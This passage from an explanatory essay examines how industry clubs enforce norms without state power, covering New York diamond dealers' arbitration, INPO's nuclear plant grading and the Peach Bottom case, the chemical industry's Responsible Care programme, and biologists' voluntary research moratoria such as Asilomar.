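Most of the brokers and cutters are ultra-Orthodox Jews who live in close religious communities. Few of them are rich or expect to pass on a business, and many would rather stop working and study religious texts. A client may leave an envelope of diamonds with a cutter and take no receipt. To explain why the cutter does not run off with it, Richman borrowed a model in which a person's well-being depends on ordinary goods (S), goods available only inside the community (R), and how fully other members take part in community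 life (Q). If R is zero, well-being is zero whatever the value of S, so a thief who has to flee his community gains nothing from the diamonds.

This assumption largely guarantees the conclusion, and Richman accepted that a few people do leave. His description of what a defaulter can lose is more persuasive. Religious leaders may deny him a role in daily prayers, honours at family ceremonies or a place for his children at a sought-after school. Many parents arrange their children's marriages, and a family that has lost respect will have more trouble making good matches. Men usually start work only after they have married and had children, so they would lose a great deal by leaving. The club's arbitrators can also take a defaulter to a rabbinical court, which can ban him from the community but very rarely does.

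### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

A boycott works only if enough people join it, and people may disagree about who deserves one. Milgrom and colleagues avoided this difficulty by assuming that all traders agree on what counts as cheating. Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast dropped the assumption in a 2012 model, and their *Law without the State* (2013) used that model to reinterpret several well-known cases.

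A hypothetical seller supplies one stone a month to each of two buyers, Anna and Ben. He charges 10 per stone and spends 6 on delivering what he promised, so he earns 4 from each honest sale. Occasionally, he can save the 6 by cheating one of them. For simplicity, assume he values money next month as much as money now.

Suppose a seller gains 6 by cheating one of his two buyers and loses 4 for each buyer who stays away for a month. He ends up 2 ahead if only the cheated buyer stays away and 2 behind if both do, so only a joint boycott deters him.

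Suppose Anna thinks it is cheating to sell a stone without mentioning a treatment that hides its flaws, while Ben thinks buyers should check for themselves. Ben considers late delivery cheating, but Anna doesn't mind waiting. If each boycotts sellers only for what he or she considers cheating, a seller can profit both from hiding flaws from Anna and from delivering late to Ben, because the two buyers never punish him for the same act.

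An arbitration panel can solve this problem without any power to punish. If it announces that both acts are breaches, and both buyers boycott the seller for any act it condemns, each breach saves him 6 but costs him 8.

Ben still needs a reason to join a boycott over a wrong done to Anna. Suppose a good stone is worth 15 to him, and an undeterred seller would cheat him with a worthless stone one month in five. Ben would then gain an average of 2 a month (four-fifths of 15, minus the price of 10). If the panel condemns everything he regards as cheating and boycotts deter the seller, he gains 5 a month.

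If Ben ignores a boycott, Anna and the seller conclude that he no longer thinks the panel's rules are worth defending, and joint boycotts end. If he joins a boycott for one month, he gives up 2 but keeps an extra 3 in every later month. He would have much less reason to join if the panel condemned only a tenth of what he regards as cheating, because the extra benefit would be only 0.3 a month and he would need seven months to recover his loss.

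Buyers must therefore expect the panel's rules to protect them too, to remain stable and to be open to complaints of their own. Hadfield and Weingast argued that these features, which people usually associate with law, also make punishment possible without a central enforcer. According to a summary by the International Center for Law & Economics, their wider aim in *What Is Law?* was to show that law does not depend conceptually on the state. The model proves that such an order can exist, but does not predict where one will arise.

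The New York club does not fully fit the model, because its arbitrators keep their reasoning private. Bernstein described a dealer who sold a stone without disclosing a new treatment that hid its flaws from the naked eye. The arbitrators cancelled the sale but fined him very little, because few dealers had heard of the treatment yet. They meant to fine later offenders heavily, and one arbitrator wanted to publish an explanation. Without an explanation, dealers who heard about the small fine could conclude that hiding the treatment was a minor matter. Many other bourses publish the principles behind new rulings without naming the parties.

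The photograph on the wall avoids most of this difficulty. Dealers who see it need to know only that the man has ignored an award, which is a simple fact and a good reason not to give him credit. They do not have to agree about treated stones.

A verdict has much less effect when dealers still consider the offender safe to trade with. In the early 1980s the club expelled Martin Rapaport, officially because he had told the press that dealers would sell to the devil. According to Bernstein, the real reason was that the club opposed the diamond price list he published. The club also asked a Jewish court to bar him from the community until he stopped publishing the list. But Rapaport had not broken any contracts. Like a Polish farmer who had sold his land to a foreigner but still paid his bills, he remained safe to trade with, and the club could not force him out of the industry. He challenged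 the expulsion in court, settled, and later became one of the club's arbitrators. Bernstein concluded that the trade's norms work only when they capture information that the market values.

### How much the courts contribute

*Commerce Without Law* (2017), a review of Richman's later book *Stateless Commerce* on the blog Credit Slips, describes a diamond market that had operated for decades largely independent of the state. But New York's courts do help the club. They refuse to hear disputes that members have agreed to arbitrate, which stops a debtor from looking for a friendlier judge. The winner of an arbitration can also ask a court to confirm the award, which gives it the force of a court judgment, and the club's rules make the debtor pay an extra 15% for legal expenses.

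Courts do not review the substance of an arbitration award, but they insist on fair procedure. In one case, a letter appeared in the club accusing one party of sympathizing with the Palestine Liberation Organization. The court sent the dispute to an independent arbitrator because the club's mostly Jewish members might seem biased.

Bernstein nevertheless thought that dealers stayed honest mainly because they feared for their reputations. Winners rarely needed a court to confirm an arbitration award. Dealers also told her that they offered nonmembers the same terms as members, although the club could not compel nonmembers to arbitrate. The rarity of court cases is weak evidence, as it was for the Maghribis. The equal terms are better evidence that reputation matters, but many nonmembers hoped to join the club and so had reason to please it.

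The courts became more important after Rapaport's challenge. The dispute had also led the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, to investigate the club, though it later dropped the matter. By 1992 the club was expelling members only after a court had affirmed the arbitrators' decision. Lawyers, once uncommon at hearings, had become common, and the arbitrators were increasingly reluctant to depart far from New York law. The club could still post a debtor's photograph without a court's help.

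The bourses also had the support of the De Beers cartel, which controlled 80–85% of the world's supply of rough diamonds in 1992. Backed by De Beers' selling organisation, the world federation made clear to dealers in new cutting centres that a steady supply of stones depended on setting up bourses and accepting arbitration. De Beers could not jail anyone, but few cutters could do without its diamonds. By 2006 its share had fallen to about 65%, which probably weakened the threat of losing supply.

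### New places and newcomers

The federation already had twenty bourses in 1992, many of them in Asia, and could no longer rely on dealers' shared religion. Its officers were discussing an international database of rulings and a fax machine in every bourse to send credit information. In the New York club, the share of Indian members rose from about 2% in the late 1980s to between 10 and 15% by 2006.

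Many of the Indian newcomers had close communities of their own. Richman reported that Palanpuri Jains, a religious minority from Gujarat in western India, led the country's diamond industry through family firms with branches in other trading centres. One exporter said his business had stayed small because he had no brother to send to Antwerp. The economist Kaivan Munshi found that a community network helped a historically disadvantaged group in India move from farming into the international diamond business within one generation. Groups that can vouch for their members have evidently found the trade easier to enter than individuals on their own.

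In July 2026 the leaders of 21 bourses elected Mehul Shah, of the Bharat Diamond Bourse in Mumbai, president of the World Federation of Diamond Bourses (Singla, *Mehul Shah Elected WFDB President*, 2026). Later that month the federation admitted a bourse in Qatar (Gulf Times, *Qatar Diamond Exchange joins World Federation of Diamond Bourses*, 2026).

Some newer exchanges are not dealers' clubs like New York's. The head of DMCC, the business district where the Dubai Diamond Exchange operates, chairs the exchange, and other DMCC officials sit on its board with diamond dealers. The exchange has its own dispute committee. DMCC has more than 1,300 diamond and precious-stone companies and describes itself as the world's largest diamond trading hub.

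Each new bourse gives dealers another place to learn about a bad debt. But a debtor fears exposure only if he expects to earn a good living from diamonds. Jardim (2026) reported in *Businesses adapt as diamond industry evolves* that in June 2026 Yoram Dvash, then the federation's president, acknowledged that the natural diamond industry was going through a challenging period. Natural stones now also compete with laboratory-grown ones. If future trade becomes less profitable, the bourses should have less power over their members.

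### Costs to outsiders

Richman found that established dealers routinely distrusted newcomers with no relatives in the business. Such a newcomer cannot easily overcome this distrust by offering a written contract, because the seller would still face the delay and expense of suing him. Bernstein thought the newcomer would have to offer a much higher price. Dealers visiting from out of town could use the New York hall only if a member guaranteed their debts there, and that member could collect 1% of every deal they made.

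Secrecy also protects insiders by making it harder for competitors to enter the business and, as Bernstein noted, by helping to prevent government regulation. But it also harms honest dealers. A member who breaks an agreement but promptly pays the arbitration award keeps a clean public record, so his next partner may never learn of the breach.

Richman considered whether Jewish dealers had kept their position by acting as a cartel that charged outsiders more. He thought the theory probably had some merit, but doubted that a cartel could last for five centuries and pointed out that the trade had admitted other ethnic groups. His doubts about cartels are less convincing in the diamond industry because, by his own account, De Beers managed the sale of nearly all the world's rough diamonds in the 1960s and still controlled most of them forty years later.

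A group that can organise a boycott of cheats can also boycott other people. In 1951 the club faced an antitrust suit over its refusal to deal with Germans after the Second World War, and it later added a warning against restraint of trade to its bylaws. Rapaport's price list threatened dealers' profits because, together with standard grading certificates, it made the market for polished stones more competitive. Certificates allowed people with little expertise to enter the trade, and retailers could find out more reliably what wholesalers and manufacturers had paid. Prices and manufacturers' profit margins fell.

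## Nuclear operators and chemical makers as industry clubs

A diamond dealer who steals mainly harms the people who trusted him, but when a reactor core melts or a chemical plant leaks poison, firms with clean records suffer too, because the public may turn against the whole industry. After two such disasters, American firms tried to police one another. Nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. In 1989 the chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that began in Canada after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984.

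INPO inspects its members' plants and grades what it finds, while Responsible Care relied for its first decade on members' reports about themselves.

### Inspections and grades

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews to describe the appalling state of nuclear safety before Three Mile Island and the transformation that followed. He gave INPO much of the credit for the change. The title refers to the plant operators, who are all threatened by an accident at any one plant. The national commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill wrote that the reaction to Three Mile Island had kept the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades. The operators also share some of the financial risk, because the Price-Anderson Act requires all of them to contribute if an accident at one plant causes more damage than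 that plant's own insurance covers.

The utilities pay for INPO, and their chief executives sit on its board. It has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). Its standards go beyond what the law requires. An inspection team usually has about 20 members, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*. INPO gives each company its own results and announces all the plants' grades at a conference of utility chief executives, but it does not publish the grades.

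This arrangement largely avoids the second-order free-rider problem. Members pay dues to a staff who do the inspecting. An executive who gets a bad grade is embarrassed in front of his rivals, the few people who understand the job as well as he does, and they lose nothing by thinking less of him.

Two outside bodies make a bad grade more serious. One is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer of nuclear plants. In 1984 it made access to INPO's evaluation reports a condition of insuring Philadelphia Electric, so a utility in that position could not easily leave INPO or hide a poor report from its insurer. The other is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them. Under NRC oversight, INPO also accredits the training programmes that the agency's rules require. Jeff Place, an INPO executive interviewed by Gallier, said INPO's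 work with a plant helps give the regulator confidence that the right things will happen.

### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania was a test of whether this pressure could work on a member that resisted. The fullest record is a letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote in January 1988 to the board of Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded it to the NRC and said it raised no new substantive issues. The letter gives INPO's version of events, but the attachments include a reply from the company.

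In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found clear evidence of declining performance. They told the chief executive, Lee Everett, that managers were unwilling to confront or correct poor work. A year later the inspectors returned ahead of schedule and recorded 431 shortcomings. INPO rated the plant "marginal", the lowest of its five grades. INPO had evaluated 44 plants since the previous visit and had given only three others that grade.

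Philadelphia Electric's managers came to the meeting prepared to dispute these results, and won four or five points. Pate then wrote to Everett that the company's staff were using their knowledge to defend the status quo, and that nothing would improve until Everett personally acknowledged the need for change. INPO also questioned whether the company was honouring the commitment to excellence that came with membership. Everett replied that Pate had misread his managers, who had disputed some findings only to help INPO improve its inspections. He accepted that the plant needed significant improvement and promised that it would one day rank among the best.

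In March 1986 operators at Peach Bottom mishandled the control rods that regulate a reactor's power. INPO had warned its members about such errors in 1983, and an engineer at the plant had removed a later INPO report on the subject from the operators' required reading. In April an INPO inspector noted that a technical adviser had kicked the operator of a running reactor behind the knee as a joke. A supervisor saw it and did not reprimand the adviser. In June the NRC issued a $200,000 penalty for a series of operator errors.

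INPO nevertheless raised the plant's grade by one step after an inspection that October. The number of unresolved or recurring findings had fallen only from 26 to 23 in two years.

The inspectors had good evidence that the plant was lax, but they had missed the worst problem, which was that operators slept on duty. Late in 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to join the operators' shifts and make them more professional. The engineers saw operators asleep and told the company's managers. When nothing improved, the engineers told the NRC. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) recounts that NRC investigators confirmed the information before the agency ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987. The sleeping had gone on for at least five months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*, so it had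 probably started by about the time INPO raised the grade.

The company kept resisting even after the shutdown. At Everett's request, INPO formed a panel of four executives from other utilities and one of its own officials to advise on the recovery. The company sent its recovery plan to the NRC in August without properly reviewing it with the panel. Pate then told a committee of the company's board that the plan put too much of the blame on the operators and that head office had not changed its basic approach. In September the NRC's chairman publicly told the company's leaders that their own management problems were as serious as the plant's. INPO put the plant back in the lowest grade. When its inspectors presented more problems in October, Everett asked, in effect, whether they didn't realise the company had just reorganised.

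In December the company showed INPO its interviews with staff only after Pate insisted. Witnesses described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

In a letter to the board dated 11 January 1988, Pate wrote that operators and plant managers had lost their posts while nobody at head office appeared to have been held accountable. He also asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC. The company's president forwarded the letter, and four days later, on 2 February, the company announced that he would retire early. Linville's *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station Status Report* (1988), an internal NRC document, described this as a response to the letter. In March, according to the NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988), the company announced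 that Everett would retire too. It also appointed an executive from another utility to run its nuclear plants.

The new chief executive told NRC officials in April that the shutdown order had been necessary (NRC, *Meeting Summary*, 1988). The agency later fined the company $1.25 million, its largest fine ever, and proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for each of 33 operators (Los Angeles Times, *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*). The plant stayed shut until the NRC voted in April 1989 to let it restart. By then the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million (Los Angeles Times, *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*).

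INPO's private warnings failed for more than two years. Before the shutdown, INPO addressed them to the chief executive, and a grade that only chief executives hear is a weak sanction when the chief executive does not accept it. A tip from outsiders and an order from the regulator stopped the sleeping. INPO's later letter probably hastened the replacement of the company's executives, but the board might have replaced them anyway, since by then the plant had been idle for nine months and the NRC had publicly rejected the company's account.

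Peach Bottom is also an unusually hard case. If a bad grade had shamed an executive into quietly fixing his plant, there would be no comparable public record, so this one failure cannot show how often the grades work.

### What Responsible Care asked of its members

Chemical firms had a similar problem of shared reputation. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) cited polls in which the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Except near the plants, people did not distinguish one company from another, so a firm could spend heavily on safety and still be blamed for a competitor's leak. Nash, who compared the environmental codes of several trade associations, observed that such codes appeared only in industries that citizens and governments thought lacked self-control, could not be trusted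 or were inherently unsafe.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required procedures but not specific results, and left firms to choose their own targets, much as AI companies' pledges later did. One code called for continuing reductions in waste without specifying how much. King and Lenox pointed out that a firm could meet this requirement by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

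Each firm assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody else had to check the report. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not done so by the time King and Lenox wrote. A member of its board described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was one reason for caution, since it often limits how far competitors may punish one another.

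The association did hold thousands of meetings a year, where leading firms could put pressure on laggards and share what they had learned about reducing pollution. If peer disapproval were enough to change firms' behavior, members should have improved faster than other chemical firms.

### Did members clean up faster?

King and Lenox tested this with the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which American factories report their emissions of listed chemicals. They used reports from 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms. The number of these firms taking part in Responsible Care rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

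The study weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol. It based the weights on the smallest spill of each chemical that firms must report to the government. A chemical with a one-pound threshold counted 5,000 times as much as one with a 5,000-pound threshold.

They then had to compare large plants with small ones. For each year and each narrow branch of the industry, they estimated how emissions normally varied with the number of employees, *s*:

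expected emissions = α + β₁*s* + β₂*s*²

A plant's score was the gap between its actual and expected emissions, in standard units. A positive score meant the plant was dirtier than usual for its size and type. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size, and its improvement was the fall in that score from one year to the next.

Members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year, or about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes. King and Lenox also ran a stricter test that compared each firm with its own record, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between firms that they had not measured. In that test, the difference was not statistically significant. But the test can detect an effect only in firms that joined or left during the period, and most members had belonged from the start. The results therefore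 provide no evidence that Responsible Care helped its members reduce emissions, and only weak evidence that it slowed their progress.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990 the average yearly reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by less than 2 points among the association's members. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have drawn outsiders' attention to firms that had not joined. If so, it helped the environment by shifting scrutiny from members to non-members.

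The study has two important limits. Its models explained less than 7% of the variation in firms' yearly improvement, partly because emissions tend to drop suddenly when a plant installs new equipment. It also measured routine pollution, while the disaster that led to Responsible Care was an accident. Members may have become better at preventing leaks or preparing for emergencies without reducing their routine emissions.

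### Why a club without penalties may attract poor performers

King and Lenox argued that a club like this suffers from adverse selection, meaning that the firms most eager to join are the ones it least wants. Suppose, for illustration, that joining costs a firm 1 in paperwork. A clean firm that outsiders already trust gains 1 from membership and breaks even. A dirty firm gains 4, because it has more to hide, and nets 3. If inspectors then force every member to meet the standard, and this costs the dirty firm another 6, it would lose 3 by joining. The clean firm already meets the standard, and its membership is now worth more because it proves that the firm does so.

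Members can also adopt the codes and then do little to follow them, which economists call moral hazard. Both problems arise only when outsiders cannot tell which members are sincere.

The data partly fit this argument. In 1990 members were dirtier than other firms of the same size and type, and they also tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry. But the association had existed since 1872 and imposed Responsible Care on firms that already belonged, so the weak codes cannot have attracted those firms. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are better evidence. They too were dirtier than firms that stayed out, but so were the firms that left. King and Lenox found no large movement of dirty firms into the programme or of clean firms out of it. Their results therefore do not establish that the lack of penalties attracted poor performers.

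Strict inspection creates a different problem. In the example, it keeps out the dirty firm, the one most likely to cause a disaster. INPO avoids this because every American nuclear utility belongs to it. Responsible Care covered a minority of chemical firms, though they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

### Outside checks

Cunningham's *Policing Pollution* (1994), a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, had already found that Responsible Care suffered from collective action problems. Lenox presented further research in 2002 and, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), credited the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. An industry representative replied that the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party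 verification.

King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that a federal report had said his work with Lenox played a direct role in reforming Responsible Care. He concluded that effective programmes usually have outsiders check compliance and rely on campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) named adverse selection, moral hazard and free riding as the main challenges for industry clubs. Writing in the trade press, Basta called Responsible Care's new compulsory compliance and audits remarkable and contrasted them with voluntary measures in other industries.

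These reforms removed the feature King and Lenox had criticised most, which was that a firm could satisfy the association simply by grading itself. But an auditor who certifies a management system confirms that the firm has procedures and follows them, and its emissions may not fall as a result. Pollution was also falling across the industry when the reforms came, so a drop in members' pollution after certification would not by itself show that certification caused it.

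The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling noted that the association could expel members, but cited research that attributed the programme's success more to pressure from executives of leading firms than to formal penalties. King and Lenox's results for the 1990s count against this view, at least for emissions, because peer pressure was then almost the only sanction in use.

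### Competing explanations

The two clubs differed in nearly every respect that might explain why one has the better reputation:

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one firm's accident on the others | Threatens public consent to every plant; all contribute to large damages | Lowers public opinion of the industry |
| Competition between members | Limited by regulation | Strong |
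| Inspection | Visiting teams grade each plant | Firms assess themselves |
| Insurance | Insurer can require INPO's reports | Not tied to the codes |
| Regulator | Can close a plant | Enforces pollution law, not the codes |

Competition matters because safety costs money. A chemical maker that skimps on it can undercut a careful rival. A utility with a protected local market had little to fear from another utility's lower costs, and it could share its methods without helping a competitor. King and Lenox made this comparison, drawing on Rees's work. They added that INPO had fewer members to watch and had the NRC behind it, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

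The clubs also had different relations with government. The chemical association began as a lobby against harmful regulation and still defended the industry's interests in Washington. Place told Gallier that INPO does not take part in policymaking. A body that both sets standards and lobbies may be tempted to treat a strict standard as a threat. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described how the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote recommended safety practices for oil companies, for years resisted a rule requiring each company to have a complete safety management system.

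All of these differences favour INPO, so comparing the two clubs cannot show which of them matters most. The outcomes are also hard to compare. King and Lenox could measure members of Responsible Care against other chemical firms, but every American nuclear utility belonged to INPO, which left no comparison group. The NRC was also regulating the same plants throughout and may deserve some of the credit that Rees gave to INPO.

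Peach Bottom offers limited evidence that a determined member can withstand every pressure except the regulator's. Inspections, grades and reports to the insurer were all in place by the end of 1984, but they did not get Philadelphia Electric to change before the NRC acted. The case does not show that the regulator could have managed alone. The NRC had also criticised the plant and fined the company in 1986 without getting results, and it learned that operators were sleeping on duty only because contractors came forward.

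New reactor companies may be a better test of the role of competition. Place told Gallier that many of them want to protect their designs as intellectual property, and that INPO was preparing nondisclosure agreements so it could talk to some of them. Those that seek a licence from the NRC will face the same regulator as the utilities and can have the same inspectors. If they share much less about their mistakes than the utilities do, competition will be a likely reason.

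## Biologists and the limits they set on research

INPO's inspectors know where every American reactor is, but a biologist can do a forbidden experiment in a few small tubes on an ordinary bench. No visiting team grades the work, and biologists belong to no single organization that could expel them. Even so, leading biologists have three times asked their whole profession to hold back: in 1974 from combining genes from different organisms in certain ways, in 2015 from editing the genes of future children, and in 2024 from building bacteria out of mirror-image molecules.

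### Norms that reward being first

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic account of scientists' norms in a 1942 essay. Universalism requires scientists to judge a claim by impersonal tests, whoever makes it. "Communism", which later writers usually call communalism, treats findings as common property, so keeping them secret is wrong. Disinterestedness forbids scientists to bend results for their own gain, and organised scepticism requires them to suspend judgement until they have checked the evidence. Merton thought scientists rarely cheated because other experts would examine their work, not because they were unusually honest.

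Scientists do not always admire these virtues. Ian Mitroff interviewed researchers who studied the Apollo moon rocks and reported in 1974 that they also saw value in secrecy and in stubborn attachment to one's own theory.

None of Merton's norms requires a researcher to forgo a possible experiment. He later stressed that scientists compete for recognition, which goes to whoever makes a discovery first. A researcher who keeps to a pause may therefore lose the credit to someone who ignores it. The wish for credit also helps to expose breaches, because a hidden experiment brings no recognition. But the breach then comes to light after the experiment has been done, and a researcher who wants money more than fame may not need to publish.

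Biologists punish one another mainly by withholding grants, jobs and publication. A biologist needs all three to work, and fellow scientists decide or advise on them. An editor or a grant panel loses little by turning an offender down, since other applicants are waiting, and this eases the second-order free-rider problem. But when one journal rejects a paper, another can still publish it. In 2015 Junjiu Huang's group in Guangzhou reported the first gene editing of human embryos, using embryos that could not have developed into babies. Huang said that *Nature* and *Science* had rejected the paper partly on ethical grounds. A less prominent journal, *Protein & Cell*, published it.

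### From a letter to a funder's rules

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, and they often put it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer class that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. As Yi recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), her teacher Robert Pollack was alarmed and urged Berg to stop the experiment. Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz told him she would not go on with the experiment.

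By 1974 several groups were planning experiments with recombinant DNA. In a letter to *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to voluntarily put off two types. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as some bacterial DNA. The signers admitted that the risk was only potential and that their request would delay or even end some worthwhile work.

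The eleven signers included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, whose experiments had helped to open the field, so their rivals could see that the people asking for a pause would lose by it too. But the pause covered only experiments, and Yi notes that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974. Boyer went on to help found the company Genentech.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as universally observed. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, written for a US bioethics commission, reports more cautiously that no violations are known. The evidence supports only the weaker claim, because nobody inspected laboratories. The pause also lasted only about seven months.

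In February 1975, about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, California, to decide whether to end the voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, reported that participants agreed most work should go ahead, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. The lowest of four safety levels required little more than laboratory coats, prompt disinfection and a ban on eating in the laboratory. The highest required air locks, filtered or incinerated exhaust air and a shower on the way out. For riskier work, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. The participants wanted to defer a few experiments, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous germs, and expected to revise the rules as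 they learned more.

The purely voluntary phase ended on the day the conference closed. According to Cook-Deegan, an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, adopted the conference's draft statement that day as interim rules for federally funded research. In June 1976 the NIH (1976) announced full guidelines, stricter than Asilomar's, for its own laboratories and the researchers it funded. Its director also planned to ask journal editors to have authors describe their precautions. Johnson (1982) recounts in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that other federal agencies adopted the guidelines and most companies chose to comply, although no funder could make them. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian 2025), the European Molecular Biology Organization played a key part in developing such guidelines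 in Europe.

The threat of legislation gave biologists a further reason to comply. Within a few years, members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on the research, some of which would have required licences or banned the work until someone had assessed the risks. None became law, and *Pathogen Security*, a later article on biosecurity, credits scientists with avoiding restrictive legislation by acting first. While the bills were pending, however, a breach by one laboratory could have led to a law restricting all of them, so biologists, like the nuclear operators, depended on each other to comply.

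### An uncertified vector

In early 1977 several groups were racing to clone the insulin gene, which meant isolating it and copying it in bacteria. To get a gene into a bacterium, researchers attach it to a vector, a small carrier molecule of DNA. Axel Ullrich, a young researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), wanted to use a promising new vector called pBR322. The NIH's committee provisionally approved it in January, but nobody could use it until the director had certified it. Ullrich heard about the approval second-hand, by telephone. According to Cook-Deegan, he apparently did not know that approval and certification were different, and he began work.

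All sides accept that the breach began as a mistake. The group learned at a meeting on 4 February that pBR322 was not certified, but kept growing and examining the clones they already had. The university's biosafety committee later found no satisfactory explanation for this. In mid-March William Rutter, who headed one of the two laboratories involved, telephoned the NIH's deputy director. He later testified that he had tried to convey what had happened without creating a need for formal disclosure. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria, waited until the NIH certified a different vector in April, and cloned the gene again. The laboratories announced their success in May without mentioning the first attempt.

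The chairman of the biosafety committee heard a rumour of the breach from a technician. The NIH office in charge of the guidelines apparently learned of it only in September, when a reporter for *Science* called. A Senate hearing followed. The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported that the researchers said they had destroyed the material as soon as they realised their error. The university and the NIH investigated and took no further action.

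A different account emerged from a lawsuit that the university brought against the drug company Eli Lilly in 1990 over the university's insulin patents. Lilly replied that the university had obtained one of the patents dishonestly. The trial judge found that Ullrich had kept purified DNA from the first experiment with his superiors' knowledge, and that data from it had gone into both the published paper and the patent application. Rutter and Howard Goodman, the head of the other laboratory, testified that they had destroyed all the DNA, but the judge did not believe them. Goodman had written "Lay low. Not approved." in his notes of a call to Genentech in March 1977.

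The judge ruled that the university could not enforce the patent. Lourie (1997), in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company*, reversed that ruling on appeal, holding that a reasonable patent examiner would not have considered compliance with the NIH's guidelines important. The university lost the case on other grounds. After twenty years of dispute, the researchers had had to repeat an experiment and had received bad publicity because of the breach, but no funder had penalised them.

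Charles Thomas of Harvard lost more over a paperwork problem. He had helped draft the guidelines but openly called the dangers imaginary. The NIH suspended his recombinant DNA grants for five months after an environmental group discovered that the agency had no formal agreement on file for his experiments. Investigators concluded that his laboratory had followed the safety rules throughout. Thomas therefore seems to have obeyed rules he thought pointless, which fits Hechter's view that control and dependence can make people comply with rules they don't believe in.

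The leniency towards UCSF is easier to understand because pBR322 turned out to be safer than the vectors already in use. But Cook-Deegan thinks Congress might have passed a stricter law if news of the breach had come out in the spring of 1977. The threat of legislation gave biologists a reason both to follow the rules and to keep quiet about colleagues who broke them.

### Martin Cline's two patients

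Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted to treat inherited blood diseases by putting working genes into patients' marrow cells. In May 1979 he asked the university's committee on human subjects for permission. He resisted outside review because he wanted to keep his ideas from competitors, but four consultants did examine the plan, and all judged it premature. In July 1980, while the committee was still undecided, he treated a woman in Israel and a sixteen-year-old girl in Italy. The committee rejected his request the day after he finished.

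Cline got approval from an Israeli committee for an experiment without recombinant DNA and told both patients that he would not use any, but then he used it. The federal Departmental Appeals Board's *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982) records his explanation that using it made success more likely and added no risk. He had therefore broken the rules protecting patients as well as the recombinant DNA guidelines.

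Rumours spread among blood specialists over the following weeks. W. French Anderson, an NIH scientist who was also interested in gene therapy, passed them to the agency's ethicist, who telephoned Cline. Cline denied everything. The NIH wrote to UCLA in September, and the *Los Angeles Times* published the story in October. The rumours had spread through the profession within three months, and they brought results because one of the people who heard them worked close to officials who could question Cline.

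The Harvard Crimson (1980) reported that UCLA asked Cline to step down temporarily as a division chief, and he later resigned from that post. The NIH withheld the remaining funding for one of his grants, worth $162,283, and put conditions on the others. It also arranged for reviewers of his future applications to see a report on what he had done. Cook-Deegan writes that several grants ended early, but the Departmental Appeals Board, which had the grant records, mentions only one. The board upheld the penalty, although one member of the council that had recommended it thought it too harsh.

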